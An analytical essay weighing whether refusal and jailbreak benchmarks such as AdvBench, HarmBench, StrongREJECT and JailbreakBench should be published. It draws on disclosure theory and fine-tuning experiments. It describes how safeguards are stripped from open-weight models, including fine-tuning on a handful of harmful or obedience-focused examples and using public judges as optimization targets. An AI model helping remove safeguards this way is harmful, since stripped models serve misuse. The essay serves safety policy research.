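# Should refusal and jailbreak benchmarks be public when they can guide safety removal?

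## What refusal and jailbreak benchmarks contain, and how they could help remove safeguards

Refusal benchmarks and jailbreak benchmarks test whether an AI language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, declines to help with harmful requests. A refusal benchmark uses a fixed set of such requests and a scoring rule to measure how often the model declines. A jailbreak benchmark measures whether the model still declines when someone uses a technique meant to get past its safeguards, such as placing the request inside an invented story. Researchers and AI companies use both to compare models, test defences and support safety claims. The best-known ones are public, so anyone can download the requests and usually the scoring code.

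Some people who download refusal and jailbreak benchmarks want to make models less safe. Safeguard removal means altering a model so that it no longer declines requests, and some people share or sell the resulting models. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts thousands of these models on a single hosting platform. A public benchmark gives anyone removing safeguards a list of requests the altered model should accept and a way to check that it does. How much this helps them, and what everyone else would lose if the list were secret, depends a good deal on what the benchmark contains.

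### How a model comes to refuse

A language model learns to decline requests mostly after its initial training on a very large body of text. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, define refusal as the mechanism by which a model returns an uninformative answer. They say developers can train refusal into the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its output, or run a separate classifier that detects a harmful topic and triggers a stock reply. Someone who downloads the weights gets only the trained behaviour and can choose whether to run a classifier.

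*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the two stages of this training for OpenAI's models. In supervised fine-tuning, a model answers risky requests while shown the written safety policy, a second model removes the unsafe answers, and the developer trains the first model to give the remaining answers without seeing the policy. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and receives a reward for each. The older reward depended on whether the model had refused correctly. The newer one, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, each between 0 and 1, so a plainly dangerous answer gets no reward however helpful it is, and a curt refusal gets little.

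This change makes refusal harder to count. A model trained the newer way may answer a borderline request with general, harmless information and leave out the operational detail. A judge (the person, rule or model that classifies responses) may record that as compliance if it checks only for an apology.

### How a benchmark turns answers into a score

For *n* harmful requests, let *r* be 1 when the judge rules the answer a refusal and 0 when it does not. Then

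$$\text{refusal rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i$$

The attack success rate measures the opposite outcome, usually under a jailbreak. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, write it as

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i),\,y\big)$$

where *x* is an attack text, *f(x)* the model's answer, *y* the harmful behaviour the attacker wants, and *c* equals 1 if the judge finds that behaviour in the answer and 0 if not.

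The two rates need not add up to 100%, because an answer can avoid refusing and still be worthless. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, therefore grade usefulness too. Their judge rates how specific and how convincing an answer is, each from 1 to 5, rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1, and computes

$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

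If a model declines nine of ten harmful requests when asked plainly, its refusal rate is 90%. Suppose it declines only six when the same requests are wrapped in a jailbreak, and answers the other four. Each answer is rated from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it is, and the two ratings are rescaled to between 0 and 1 and averaged. One answer is detailed and credible, so it gets 5 on both and scores 1. Another sounds credible but is vague, so it gets 2 for specificity and 4 for convincingness, which rescale to 0.25 and 0.75 and give a score of 0.5. The other two are gibberish and score 0. The attack success rate is 40% with a judge that only searches for refusal phrases, but 10% with one that counts only scores above 0.5.

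In practice, the gap between scoring methods can be much wider. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested attacks that translate a request into a rarely used language, trying 50 requests on each of three models. Phrase matching counted 144 of the 150 cases as successes (96.0%), while a language model following the StrongREJECT instructions counted four (2.7%). When the team read the 50 final answers selected for one of the models, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

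The measured success rate of an attack also depends on the number of tries. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if each independent try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 90 tries is 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, about 60%. A benchmark that counts any success among many tries will therefore report a far higher rate than one that allows a single try on the same model. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) conclude in *SoK* that an attack success rate describes a whole configuration of model, attack, defence, sample of requests and judge, not the attack alone.

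### Four early benchmarks

AdvBench, a set of 520 short requests, was published in 2023 with a paper by Andy Zou and colleagues on automatically generated strings of text that made models comply. According to *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), numerous later studies reused it as a refusal benchmark, although it was made to test an attack. That review says the requests were curated by hand, while Souly and colleagues say a language model generated them. Models trained to refuse already declined nearly all of the requests in plain form in 2023, but the set is still in use. The 50 requests in the translation experiment came from AdvBench.

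HarmBench followed in February 2024 with 510 harmful behaviours, some involving images or accompanying documents. Mazeika and colleagues had found at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier papers and wanted to make results comparable. They ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences. They split the behaviours into 100 for development and 410 for testing, and forbade tuning on the test set.

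StrongREJECT, from the same month, has 313 requests in six categories that all the major providers prohibit. Its purpose is to show whether a jailbreak extracts useful help or is "empty", meaning that it gets the model to respond but not to give useful help.

The last of the four is smaller but has more parts. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, assembled 100 harmful requests, a leaderboard and a repository of working attacks. They also wrote 100 benign requests on matching topics, to catch models that decline anything with an alarming word in it. (What they call the refusal rate is the share of these benign requests declined. Llama 2, a model from Meta, declined more than 60%.)

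The benchmarks share some of their harmful requests. JailbreakBench took 18% of its requests from AdvBench and 27% from HarmBench and a related competition, and StrongREJECT took about a tenth of its requests from AdvBench. Withdrawing any one of these benchmarks would leave some of its requests available in another.

### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark has several parts, and its makers can release some without the others, though people tend to discuss publishing it as a single decision.

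| Part | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Harmful requests | The plain text of what the model should decline |
| Jailbreak artifacts | Working attack texts, sometimes with the answers they produced |
| Judge | The phrase list, scoring instructions or trained classifier that labels each answer |
| Reference answers | Full or partial answers of the kind the request seeks |
| Scores | Results for named models, attacks and defences |
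| Written design | The categories of harm, the way the requests were written, and the checks on them |

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) shows how far the parts of a benchmark can be separated. To test its downloadable models, the company applied known jailbreaks, under the name StrongREJECT, to requests from its in-house test and graded the answers with its own policy graders. The card reports the scores in a table, with safe answers in about 98% to 99% of cases for the larger model. Outsiders can learn from the table that the models resisted known attacks, but they cannot use it to rerun the test.

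Design choices also affect how dangerous each part of a benchmark is. Souly and colleagues picked requests that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, so that researchers could publish models' responses without spreading hard-to-find information. JailbreakBench stores a short affirmative reply with each request, and its attack repository includes the responses the attacks obtained. A benchmark that stored expert answers about weapons would be more dangerous, even if its list of requests were similar.

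### Three ways publication might help safeguard removal

Attackers can disable safeguards by retraining a model on harmful examples, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes. The most direct use of a benchmark is as a ready-made, sorted collection of requests for that retraining. Benchmarks often lack the harmful answers, which makes them less useful for some kinds of retraining, and some may also be too small. Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *ClearHarm*, released 179 requests about weapons and malicious code and described that number as enough for evaluation but not for training. They cite no experiment to support this, and AdvBench and HarmBench are each nearly three times as large.

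A benchmark can also serve as an optimization target, a score that someone adjusts a model to raise or lower, whatever the score was meant to measure. A person who alters a model needs to check whether the change worked, and a published test with an automatic judge lets them do this easily and as often as needed. Mazeika and colleagues warn that methods tuned directly on the metric can game it, and Chao and colleagues bar submissions that use the benchmark's own judge. Such rules protect a leaderboard from researchers who optimize for the score, but they don't constrain someone who never submits results.

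For someone removing a model's safeguards, the quality of the judge matters more than the rules do. If the judge only matches refusal phrases, a model can reach a refusal rate of zero while producing nonsense, and Souly and colleagues found that jailbreaks which defeat safety training also tend to make the model less capable. A judge that also grades usefulness would expose this damage, which makes it a better tool for developers but also for people removing safeguards.

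Finally, a score can be used to advertise a stripped model or compare it with others. 10a Labs describes a commercial service that commissioned a stripped model with a reported refusal rate of 2.2%. With a shared public test, customers could check that figure and rank rival products by it. Publication probably adds least to this use, because sellers can quote a private test, and a ranking helps people find a stripped model but doesn't make any model easier to strip. Researchers also score stripped models. Souly and colleagues added one to their trials because few jailbreaks worked on the other three models, and they needed some truly harmful answers to test their judge on.

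### Hosted and open-weight models

The effect of a leaked or published attack depends on who holds the model. Users reach a hosted model only through its developer's service. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the usual protections for hosted models as training, content classifiers and enforcement of usage policies. After an attack becomes public, the developer can change any of these for every user. Chao and colleagues found that one popular jailbreak template succeeded on 90% of requests against Vicuna, a downloadable model, and on none against two OpenAI models. They think OpenAI had probably patched its models against the template. This is weak evidence of a patch, because the template also failed every time against Llama 2, which is downloadable too.

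Anyone can download, change and copy the parameters of an open-weight model, so nobody can recall it after release. Hosting platforms can delete copies, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a significant barrier to casual misuse, but motivated people can keep or repost their own. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, add that an update works only if downstream developers choose to adopt it. People who want a model without safeguards have good reason not to.

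The parts of a benchmark pose different risks to hosted and open-weight models. Jailbreak artifacts threaten hosted models most, because someone who has the weights can change the model itself and has less need for a jailbreak. An artifact also becomes less useful once the developer patches the weakness it exploits. Harmful requests, used as examples or as a target for removing safeguards, matter mainly for open-weight models, because developers cannot patch copies that people have already downloaded. These risks overlap, since attackers can study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar hosted ones, and some developers let customers retrain hosted models. Bowen and colleagues report that researchers have got past the checks on such retraining, though the developer can still tighten or withdraw the service.

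### The question as one about counterfactual effect

The effect of publishing part of a benchmark is the difference between what attackers or defenders can do with that part and what they could do without it. This difference is more useful for deciding what to publish than the mere possibility that someone could use the benchmark to remove a model's safeguards. Regulators and researchers already reason this way about model weights when they assess marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond that from existing models and other technologies.

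Without a particular public benchmark, people who want to remove safeguards would still have other material to use. Hong and colleagues pooled 445,752 jailbreak prompt pairs from 48 sources, and 10a Labs searched for material tied to safeguard removal and found 178 datasets that it classed as malicious. New requests are also easy to produce, and the ClearHarm team got theirs by asking a commercial language model. Defenders have substitutes too, since any company can write a private test, but results from different private tests are hard to compare, which is the problem HarmBench was meant to solve.

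Chao and colleagues defended their own release by arguing that most attack code was already public, that search engines could supply most of the information the attacks sought, and that defenders could train models on the published attacks. The argument about search engines addresses only the harm done by the answers. An attacker can also use the requests as training examples or the judge as a target, and may not care what the answers reveal. Developers of each new benchmark can truthfully cite earlier ones to show that theirs adds little, but a series of small additions can amount to a large one, a problem the *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises about model releases.

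We should therefore consider the requests, artifacts, judge, reference answers, scores and written design separately. For each, we should ask how much publishing it would add to what someone removing safeguards can already do with material in circulation, and how much keeping it private would limit developers, researchers and outside checkers.

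## Theory of when publication helps attackers more than defenders

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the legal scholar Swire (2004) argued that the computer security slogan "there is no security through obscurity" and the wartime slogan "loose lips sink ships" are each right in their own setting. He compared two effects of disclosure. It can help attackers by revealing a weakness they would otherwise have missed, and it can help defenders by teaching them how to fix the weakness or by alerting more of them to it. He ranked each effect only as high or low, so the model has four cases and no numerical values. Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) calls it "semi-mathematical".

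| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Public domain | Open source |
| Helps attackers a lot | Military | Information sharing |

The parts of a benchmark belong in different cells. Scores and descriptions of the benchmark's design help defenders a good deal and attackers only a little, so they are close to the open-source case. Expert reference answers about weapons are close to the military case. Jailbreak artifacts resemble information sharing, because both attackers and developers preparing a patch can use them. AdvBench is by now public domain, and one more copy of it changes little for anyone. The requests in a new benchmark are harder to classify, since their value to attackers depends on how easily they could write their own.

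Swire also explained why secrecy protects a military base better than it protects software. A hidden trap may catch the first intruder, but it works less well against someone who can keep trying and learn from each failure, as hackers can with firewalls and mass-market programs. In an exchange on a security mailing list, Aitel (2004) argued that an attacker can run any program as many times as the attack requires. Swire replied that this is not true when the program runs on somebody else's system.

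Hiding a benchmark hinders attackers less when a model is open-weight than when it is hosted. Someone who has downloaded a model can privately send it any number of requests and see whether it still refuses. Without the benchmark, they lose a convenient set of questions but can still test the model with others.

How much publication helps defenders depends largely on whether the discloser can reach them privately. An army can identify its own forces and order them to adopt a better defence. Swire thought disclosure more useful where there are many third-party users, no way to inform only the friendly ones, and no hierarchy to put a defence in place. AI is somewhere in between. The makers of a benchmark could send it privately to the largest companies, but university researchers, small developers and outside checkers are numerous and harder to verify. Companies also have commercial reasons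 for secrecy or openness, which *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* treats separately from security, so they may keep a safety test private for reasons unrelated to attackers.

### Could attackers get it anyway, and would a fix spread?

In 2019 OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, a text generator, for fear of misuse, and critics of the delay drew on arguments from computer security. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned against applying those arguments to AI. Openness suits software flaws because vendors can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and it reaches many users automatically, but AI research may lack all three advantages.

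Shevlane and Dafoe compare how much a publication helps attackers and defenders. For attackers, this depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. For defenders, it also depends on how many people will work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how easily it spreads.

Attackers can easily get plain harmful requests without a benchmark, but getting a well-tested judge takes more work. Shevlane and Dafoe expect publication to matter most to people in a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, who can apply a piece of knowledge but couldn't have produced it. An expert in safeguard removal can build a private test, and a novice can download a model whose safeguards someone else has removed. People in between gain from a public benchmark because they can follow a removal method but would struggle to check the result.

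Defensive knowledge can also help attackers directly. The researchers who built Grover, a fake news generator, found that their detector was worse at catching articles that had already passed its filter, unless they retrained it on many such articles. Shevlane and Dafoe count this as a reason not to give detectors away. A public judge has a similar weakness when someone uses it as an optimization target.

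Open-weight models differ from ordinary software most in how fixes spread. Shevlane and Dafoe compare software with locks. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system, building by building. Downloaded models are like those locks, because the developer cannot fix the copies in circulation. Publishing a benchmark therefore helps defenders mainly with hosted services and future models, while attackers can use it on every open-weight model already released.

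Shevlane and Dafoe reject researchers' common excuse that somebody else will publish soon or that a release adds little to the existing literature. They want researchers to ask instead which decision they would like the whole field to adopt. This is a fair challenge to the JailbreakBench team's defence that most attack code was already public. The challenge is strongest for material the field could still hold back, such as expert answers about weapons. It is weaker for plain requests, because no agreement among researchers could recall the ones in circulation or stop attackers from writing more.

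They tentatively conclude that for a significant fraction of AI research that carries a risk of misuse, publication does more harm than good to security. They leave out other benefits of openness, such as scientific progress and the ability to hold laboratories to account. Their conclusion also rests largely on misuse that exploits social habits no patch can change, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. A refusal benchmark is a different kind of publication, so it may not fall in the harmful fraction.

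### Deadlines, and whether finding flaws pays

Economists have studied disclosure mostly as a question of timing. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) considers how long a public body should protect a vendor from publicity while the vendor prepares a patch. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) summarises an earlier version of the model, in which vendors save money by working slowly, while the chance that an attacker independently finds the flaw rises with time. Immediate publication exposes users before a patch exists, and permanent silence lets the vendor delay. The best policy is a deadline somewhat shorter than the vendor would like, even if some users never install the patch.

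*Network Security*, an economics discussion paper, points out that an update protects only the customers who install it, while the announcement helps hackers work out the flaw. Ozment also describes a model by Hasan Cavusoglu and colleagues in which, when several vendors share a flaw, no disclosure policy can guarantee that all of them will patch it. Jailbreaks that work on several companies' models raise the same difficulty.

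Disclosure deadlines make sense for a jailbreak artifact that works on a hosted model, because the developer can use the time to fix the flaw. They make less sense for a list of harmful requests, which describes what a model should refuse and gives the developer nothing to fix. Delaying the list only postpones whatever effect publication has.

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, went further and doubted that finding and disclosing flaws reduces harm at all. Suppose a well-meaning researcher has just discovered a flaw. If she discloses it, the vendor issues a patch, but attackers also learn of the flaw and exploit users who are slow to install it, at a cost of *C*<sub>pub</sub>. If she keeps quiet, there may be no cost. But an attacker may rediscover the flaw, with probability *p*<sub>r</sub>, and exploit it in secret at a cost of *C*<sub>priv</sub> before it becomes public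 and causes the other cost as well. Disclosure reduces the expected harm only if

$$p_r\,(C_{\text{priv}} + C_{\text{pub}}) > C_{\text{pub}}$$

If secret attacks do a quarter as much harm as public ones, the chance of rediscovery must exceed 80% for publication to help defenders more than attackers. Rescorla's data on 1,391 flaws gave only weak evidence that searching reduces the number left to find. Even on assumptions that favoured disclosure, finding half of them would take about two and a half years. With so many flaws left, and people finding them in random order, two searchers would rarely find the same one.

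Ozment replied by counting rediscoveries among 182 flaws that Microsoft credited to outside reporters between 2002 and 2004. At least 14 (7.7%) had two or three independent finders, and the true number was probably higher, because only reports made before the patch could count. Rediscovery is therefore not negligible, but 7.7% is far below 80%. The count also covers honest reporters over a few months rather than attackers over the lifetime of a program, so it can't settle whether Rescorla's condition holds.

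For plain harmful requests the chance of rediscovery is close to 100%, which can show that publishing them adds little harm. Easy discovery also favours disclosure in *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, a game-theoretic model in which disclosure can be the best policy only when hackers can easily search for flaws. But both models assume that disclosure comes with an update. Publishing requests repairs nothing in a downloaded model, so it prevents no later attacks on it. The case for publishing a benchmark therefore has to rest on another benefit, which is mainly better measurement.

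### Why hidden tests deter cheating, and whom they deter

Secrecy can also make a test harder to game. Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study everything if they didn't know which part the examiners would choose. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) modelled this idea in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*. In their model, a worker knows which of two tasks is easier, but the employer doesn't and wants balanced effort on both. If the employer announces how much each task pays, the worker concentrates on the easy one. If the employer instead announces two possible pay schemes, each favouring a different task, and picks one at random, a risk-averse worker will spread effort across both tasks as insurance.

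The employer must pay the worker more to accept this uncertainty. Ederer and colleagues prove that an open scheme does better if the worker has no private knowledge, if the worker cares too little about risk, or if the employer has no strong need for balance.

Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, study a judge who accepts or rejects people according to a single score. The judge announces the rule, and people can then pay to raise their scores without becoming any better qualified. Someone at score *x* moves to *x′* only if the improved chance of acceptance exceeds the cost:

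$$f(x') - f(x) > c(x, x')$$

In one of their examples, people have scores from 1 to 100, and those at 50 or above are qualified. Each person gains 1 from being accepted and loses 1/3 for each point they add to their score. If the judge accepts everyone at 52 or above, nobody unqualified gets in, because even a person at 49 would need three more points, which would cancel the gain from acceptance. But the qualified people at 50 and 51 must lose 2/3 and 1/3 to reach 52, a total waste of 1 if there is one person at each score.

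Suppose the judge instead accepts people who score 49 with probability one third, people who score 50 with probability two thirds, and everyone who scores 51 or more. Each extra point then raises the chance of acceptance by at most one third and takes effort worth one third, so nobody gains by moving. The expected number of mistakes, all at 49 and 50, is only two thirds. Randomness removes the reward for cheating, and the loss from these mistakes is smaller than the effort saved.

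The result depends on the judge keeping to the announced rule. Once nobody cheats, the judge would do better to return to a sharp cut-off at 50, and people who foresee this will start cheating again. Braverman and Garg also assume that people can lower their scores without effort or expense.

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues apply both models to AI to support their proposal that a benchmark's content be private and its design public. The developer is the test-taker, and a hidden, changing test set is the source of randomness. They also cite work in which secrecy backfires. Hiding a rule can make it less accurate if the judge doesn't know what people believe about it, and groups who pool their results can partly infer a hidden rule that stays fixed. The argument still fits a developer who wants a good safety score, because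 if the developer doesn't know which requests will come up, the surest way to score well is to make the model refuse harmful requests in general.

People removing safeguards want the opposite score, and the argument for hidden scoring mostly fails for them. Hidden scoring works by making a reward uncertain, but they don't depend on the benchmark's owner for a reward. They want a model that complies, and they can see for themselves whether they have one. They also aren't faking anything, since a model that answers harmful requests really has changed and a hidden test would correctly show it. Unlike the worker in Ederer and colleagues' model, someone who wants help only with malicious code doesn't need to balance effort across categories. And under Braverman and Garg's assumption that lowering a score takes no effort, random scoring could never make a lower score take too much effort to pursue.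 Removing safeguards does take work and may damage the model, but hiding the test adds to these difficulties only by making results harder to check.

The theoretical models do apply to people who sell language models with the safety training removed. A seller could tune a model to comply with the requests in a public benchmark and advertise a refusal rate near zero, even though the model still refuses many other requests. A hidden test would expose this, but it would mainly help customers who want a model with its safety training properly removed.

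### The net effect of publishing

The case for keeping a benchmark from people who remove safeguards therefore rests on how much it would help them, weighed against what defenders gain. For each part of the benchmark,

$$\text{net effect} = B - (p_1 - p_0)\times H$$

where *B* is the harm that defenders can prevent only because of publication, *p*₀ and *p*₁ are an attacker's chances of success without and with it, and *H* is the harm that follows from success.

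In a purely illustrative example, a successful attack causes 100 units of harm, and publishing a set of plain requests lets defenders prevent 3 units. If publication raises the attacker's chance of success from 90% to 91%, it adds 1 unit of expected harm, so the net effect is 3 − 1 = +2. If publishing expert reference answers brings the same benefit but raises the chance from 10% to 30%, it adds 20 units of expected harm, so the net effect is 3 − 20 = −17.

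Publication breaks even when the added chance equals *B*/*H*, here three percentage points. If success caused 10,000 units of harm and the benefit stayed the same, the break-even point would fall to 0.03 of a percentage point, which few experiments could detect. The benefit would probably grow too, since Shevlane and Dafoe expect higher stakes to magnify both harm and benefit. But for the worst harms, a study that finds "no measurable effect" offers little reassurance.

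### When one success is enough

An attacker's own chance of success matters less when he can copy somebody else's result. After one person has stripped an open-weight model and shared it, nobody else needs to repeat the work. The relevant figure is then the chance that at least one of *N* producers succeeds. As with repeated tries at a jailbreak, if each has the same chance *p* and they succeed or fail independently,

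$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1-(1-p)^N$$

A contributor to the network operators' mailing list NANOG (2004) argued against Rescorla that if each of 100 attempts has a 0.5% chance of finding a flaw, at least one will find it about 39% of the time.

Field research puts the number of producers of stripped models at 1,055. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 1% chance of stripping a new model well, and that withholding a benchmark would halve that chance.

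| Independent producers | Chance of at least one success at 1% each | At 0.5% each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 39.4% |
| 1,055 | 99.9975% | 99.5% |

With 1,055 producers, secrecy that halves each one's chance of success lowers the chance that a stripped version appears by only half a percentage point. The expected number of successes falls from about ten to about five, but one is enough because others can copy it. With five producers, the same secrecy halves the overall chance.

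The assumption of independence is doubtful. Ozment attributed rediscovery partly to people using similar tools to look for flaws and rushing to try each new technique. Producers of stripped models probably share methods too, so they would tend to succeed or fail together. If the 1,055 producers amounted to only 20 independent groups, secrecy would matter again, because halving each group's chance of success from 1% to 0.5% would cut the chance of at least one success from 18.2% to 9.5%.

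For most current open-weight models, though, 1% is surely too low, given the thousands of stripped models that 10a Labs counted. If each of the 20 groups had a 50% chance, halving it to 25% would still leave a 99.7% chance that at least one succeeds. Producers also differ in skill, and a few experts who would succeed even without the benchmark are enough to supply everyone else, including the people in the Goldilocks zone whom secrecy would otherwise hold back.

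Even where a first success is almost certain, secrecy may delay it and make the resulting model worse. If producers try one after another, secrecy doubles the average wait from 100 attempts to 200. It also reduces the number of stripped models from ten to five, so the best of them is likely to be worse. The delay helps only if defenders can use the time.

The conclusion fails when attackers can't share a success. For example, when customers can retrain a hosted model, each attacker must get past the provider's checks separately and may lose access afterwards. Harm then grows with the number of successes, so halving each attacker's chance of success roughly halves the harm.

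It also fails when removal is so hard that very few people can attempt it, or when each attempt is very unlikely to work. With 1,055 independent producers and a 0.01% chance each, at least one would succeed about 10% of the time, and halving each chance would cut that to about 5%. This could happen if altering a model required very expensive equipment, or if its developer found a way to make refusal resist retraining. Secrecy would therefore protect most where safeguards are hardest to remove, but claims to have such safeguards are also the ones outsiders most need to test.

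## Experiments on whether safeguard removal depends on published prompts

No experiment appears to have directly measured how much publishing a benchmark raises an attacker's chance of success. But researchers have studied whether safeguard removal extends to requests not used in the process, whether it requires harmful requests at all, and whether a model that no longer refuses gives useful help.

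### Removal carries over to new requests

An experiment in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) suggests that removing a model's safeguards with a small set of harmful requests also makes it comply with requests outside that set. If so, a long, varied list of requests is less valuable to an attacker than it would be if removal worked one request at a time. The team, from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, used 51 harmful requests with compliant answers to remove the safeguards from two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion parameters. They then scored the models on 1,111 other questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. On the biology questions, the original Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5%, while altered ones complied with up to 95%. The subject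 wasn't entirely new to the altered models, since the 51 requests included some about biological weapons.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, had already found the same pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune (train further on their own examples). They tested it on 330 requests in 11 categories that OpenAI or Meta prohibited. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the share of responses that received the worst harmfulness rating rose from 1.8% to 91.8%.

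Even fewer examples can be enough. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) fine-tuned five open-weight models on ten synthetic harmful examples each and tested them on separate requests from AdvBench, JailbreakBench and a third public set. Ordinary fine-tuning produced attack success rates between 68% and 79%. In *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, Shi, Chen and Shen (2026) found that, after safeguard removal, a 320-billion-parameter model refused at similar rates on sets that overlapped with the requests used for removal and on unseen requests. The rates were 13.1% and 15.2% respectively for AdvBench, 15.0% and 19.6% for JailbreakBench, and 38.0% and 32.7% for StrongREJECT.

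This makes sense if refusal depends more on one shared mechanism than on many separately learned responses. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal signals of a Llama model before and after fine-tuning weakened its refusals. The altered model still had a signal to refuse, but a stronger signal to comply outweighed it. Copying the original model's final-layer state into the altered model closed 96.9% of the gap between the two models' preferences for refusing.

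Making a published list longer therefore adds little to its usefulness as training material. The results also cast doubt on the ClearHarm team's view that its 179 requests are too few for training, since other teams needed between ten and 100 harmful examples. But those examples included answers, which ClearHarm and most other benchmarks leave out. A small benchmark with full harmful answers could therefore be more useful for removing safeguards than a much larger one without them.

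### Harmless training data can weaken refusal too

Models can also lose their safeguards by accident. Businesses often fine-tune a general model for a job such as tutoring or answering medical questions, and the training examples may contain nothing harmful. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless examples weakened refusal in both models they tested, and Guo and colleagues later found that refusal fell much more after fine-tuning on only 100 such examples.

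| Study | Model | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.5–5.5% | 23.9–31.8% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 0–0.6% | 12.1–18.8% |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 6.2% | 66.9–75.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) | 7.3% | 63.6–73.6% |

The ranges cover different sets of harmless training data. In addition, Qi's team counted only answers with the worst harmfulness rating, while Guo's team counted every answer that the judge labeled unsafe. The table therefore can't show that newer models are more fragile.

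Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the training examples contain no explicitly harmful content. Qi and colleagues wrote ten such examples, designed to make GPT-3.5 Turbo put obedience first. After fine-tuning, the model's answers to 87.3% of the test requests received the worst rating. None of the moderation systems the team tried flagged the examples.

Fine-tuning on harmful examples still removes safeguards somewhat more effectively than fine-tuning on harmless data. In Asif and Amiri's experiments, attack success rates against Llama 3.1 reached 69% to 75% after fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, compared with 33% to 40% after fine-tuning on mathematics, medical questions or general instructions. But the ten harmful examples were synthetic, and an attacker can produce that many without access to a benchmark.

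Withholding a list of requests is therefore likely to have little effect on an attacker who wants training material. It may delay the attacker by a few hours, but it can't stop safeguard removal that needs only a handful of home-made examples or no harmful examples at all. This reasoning doesn't apply to expert answers, which are much harder to replace.

It also does not cover the use of a benchmark as an optimization target. The effect of fine-tuning varies a great deal with how it is done, so an attacker who can't predict the outcome needs some way to measure it. When Guo and colleagues restricted how far training could change the model, attack success after training on 100 harmless examples was only 2.4% for Llama and 4.5% for Qwen. With 5,000 examples, it reached 44.8% for Llama and 9.1% for Qwen.

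However, an attacker can easily tell whether a model complies with 2% or 75% of harmful requests by writing just 20 of them. Such a small test is inadequate only when the attacker wants to compare two versions that both comply with nearly everything. If the true compliance rate is around 90%, the margin of error is about ±13 percentage points with 20 requests, but only about ±3 with StrongREJECT's 313. A public benchmark would therefore help an attacker more with refining a model whose safeguards are already removed than with removing them.

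### When a model agrees but helps little

Souly and colleagues found that jailbreaks can lower the quality of a model's answers as well as stop it from refusing. Most earlier automatic judges did not account for this loss of quality and scored such answers too highly.

This loss is hard to measure on real harmful requests, because few researchers can check whether instructions for making a weapon would work. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) instead trained models to refuse questions on harmless subjects with known answers, such as mathematics, and then used jailbreaks to make the models answer. Across eight jailbreaks and five sets of questions, the models consistently became less accurate. On mathematics, accuracy fell by up to 92%.

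More capable models lose less performance when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested 28 jailbreaks on the company's Claude models. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model in the study, lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark performance, while Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% at maximum thinking effort. The researchers advise developers not to rely on such losses when arguing that a frontier model is safe.

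Those experiments concern jailbreaks, which leave the model itself unchanged. Altering a model can damage it too. Dombrowski and colleagues asked their models 100 harmless trivia questions and found that the fine-tuned versions' answers were typically rated 10 to 30 percentage points worse than the originals'. The loss was smaller in larger models, and a different method of removing safeguards caused almost none. Multiple-choice tests of the same models showed no significant loss of knowledge, so an attacker who relied on those tests would have missed the damage.

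Guo and colleagues' results show that attack success rate alone can mislead about how useful a fine-tuned model is. After Llama 3.1 was fine-tuned on 100 harmless examples, its attack success rate was 75.4%, and its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, had fallen from 68.6% to 55.0%. After 5,000 examples, the attack success rate was similar, at 71.2%, but the MMLU score had fallen to 28.0%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

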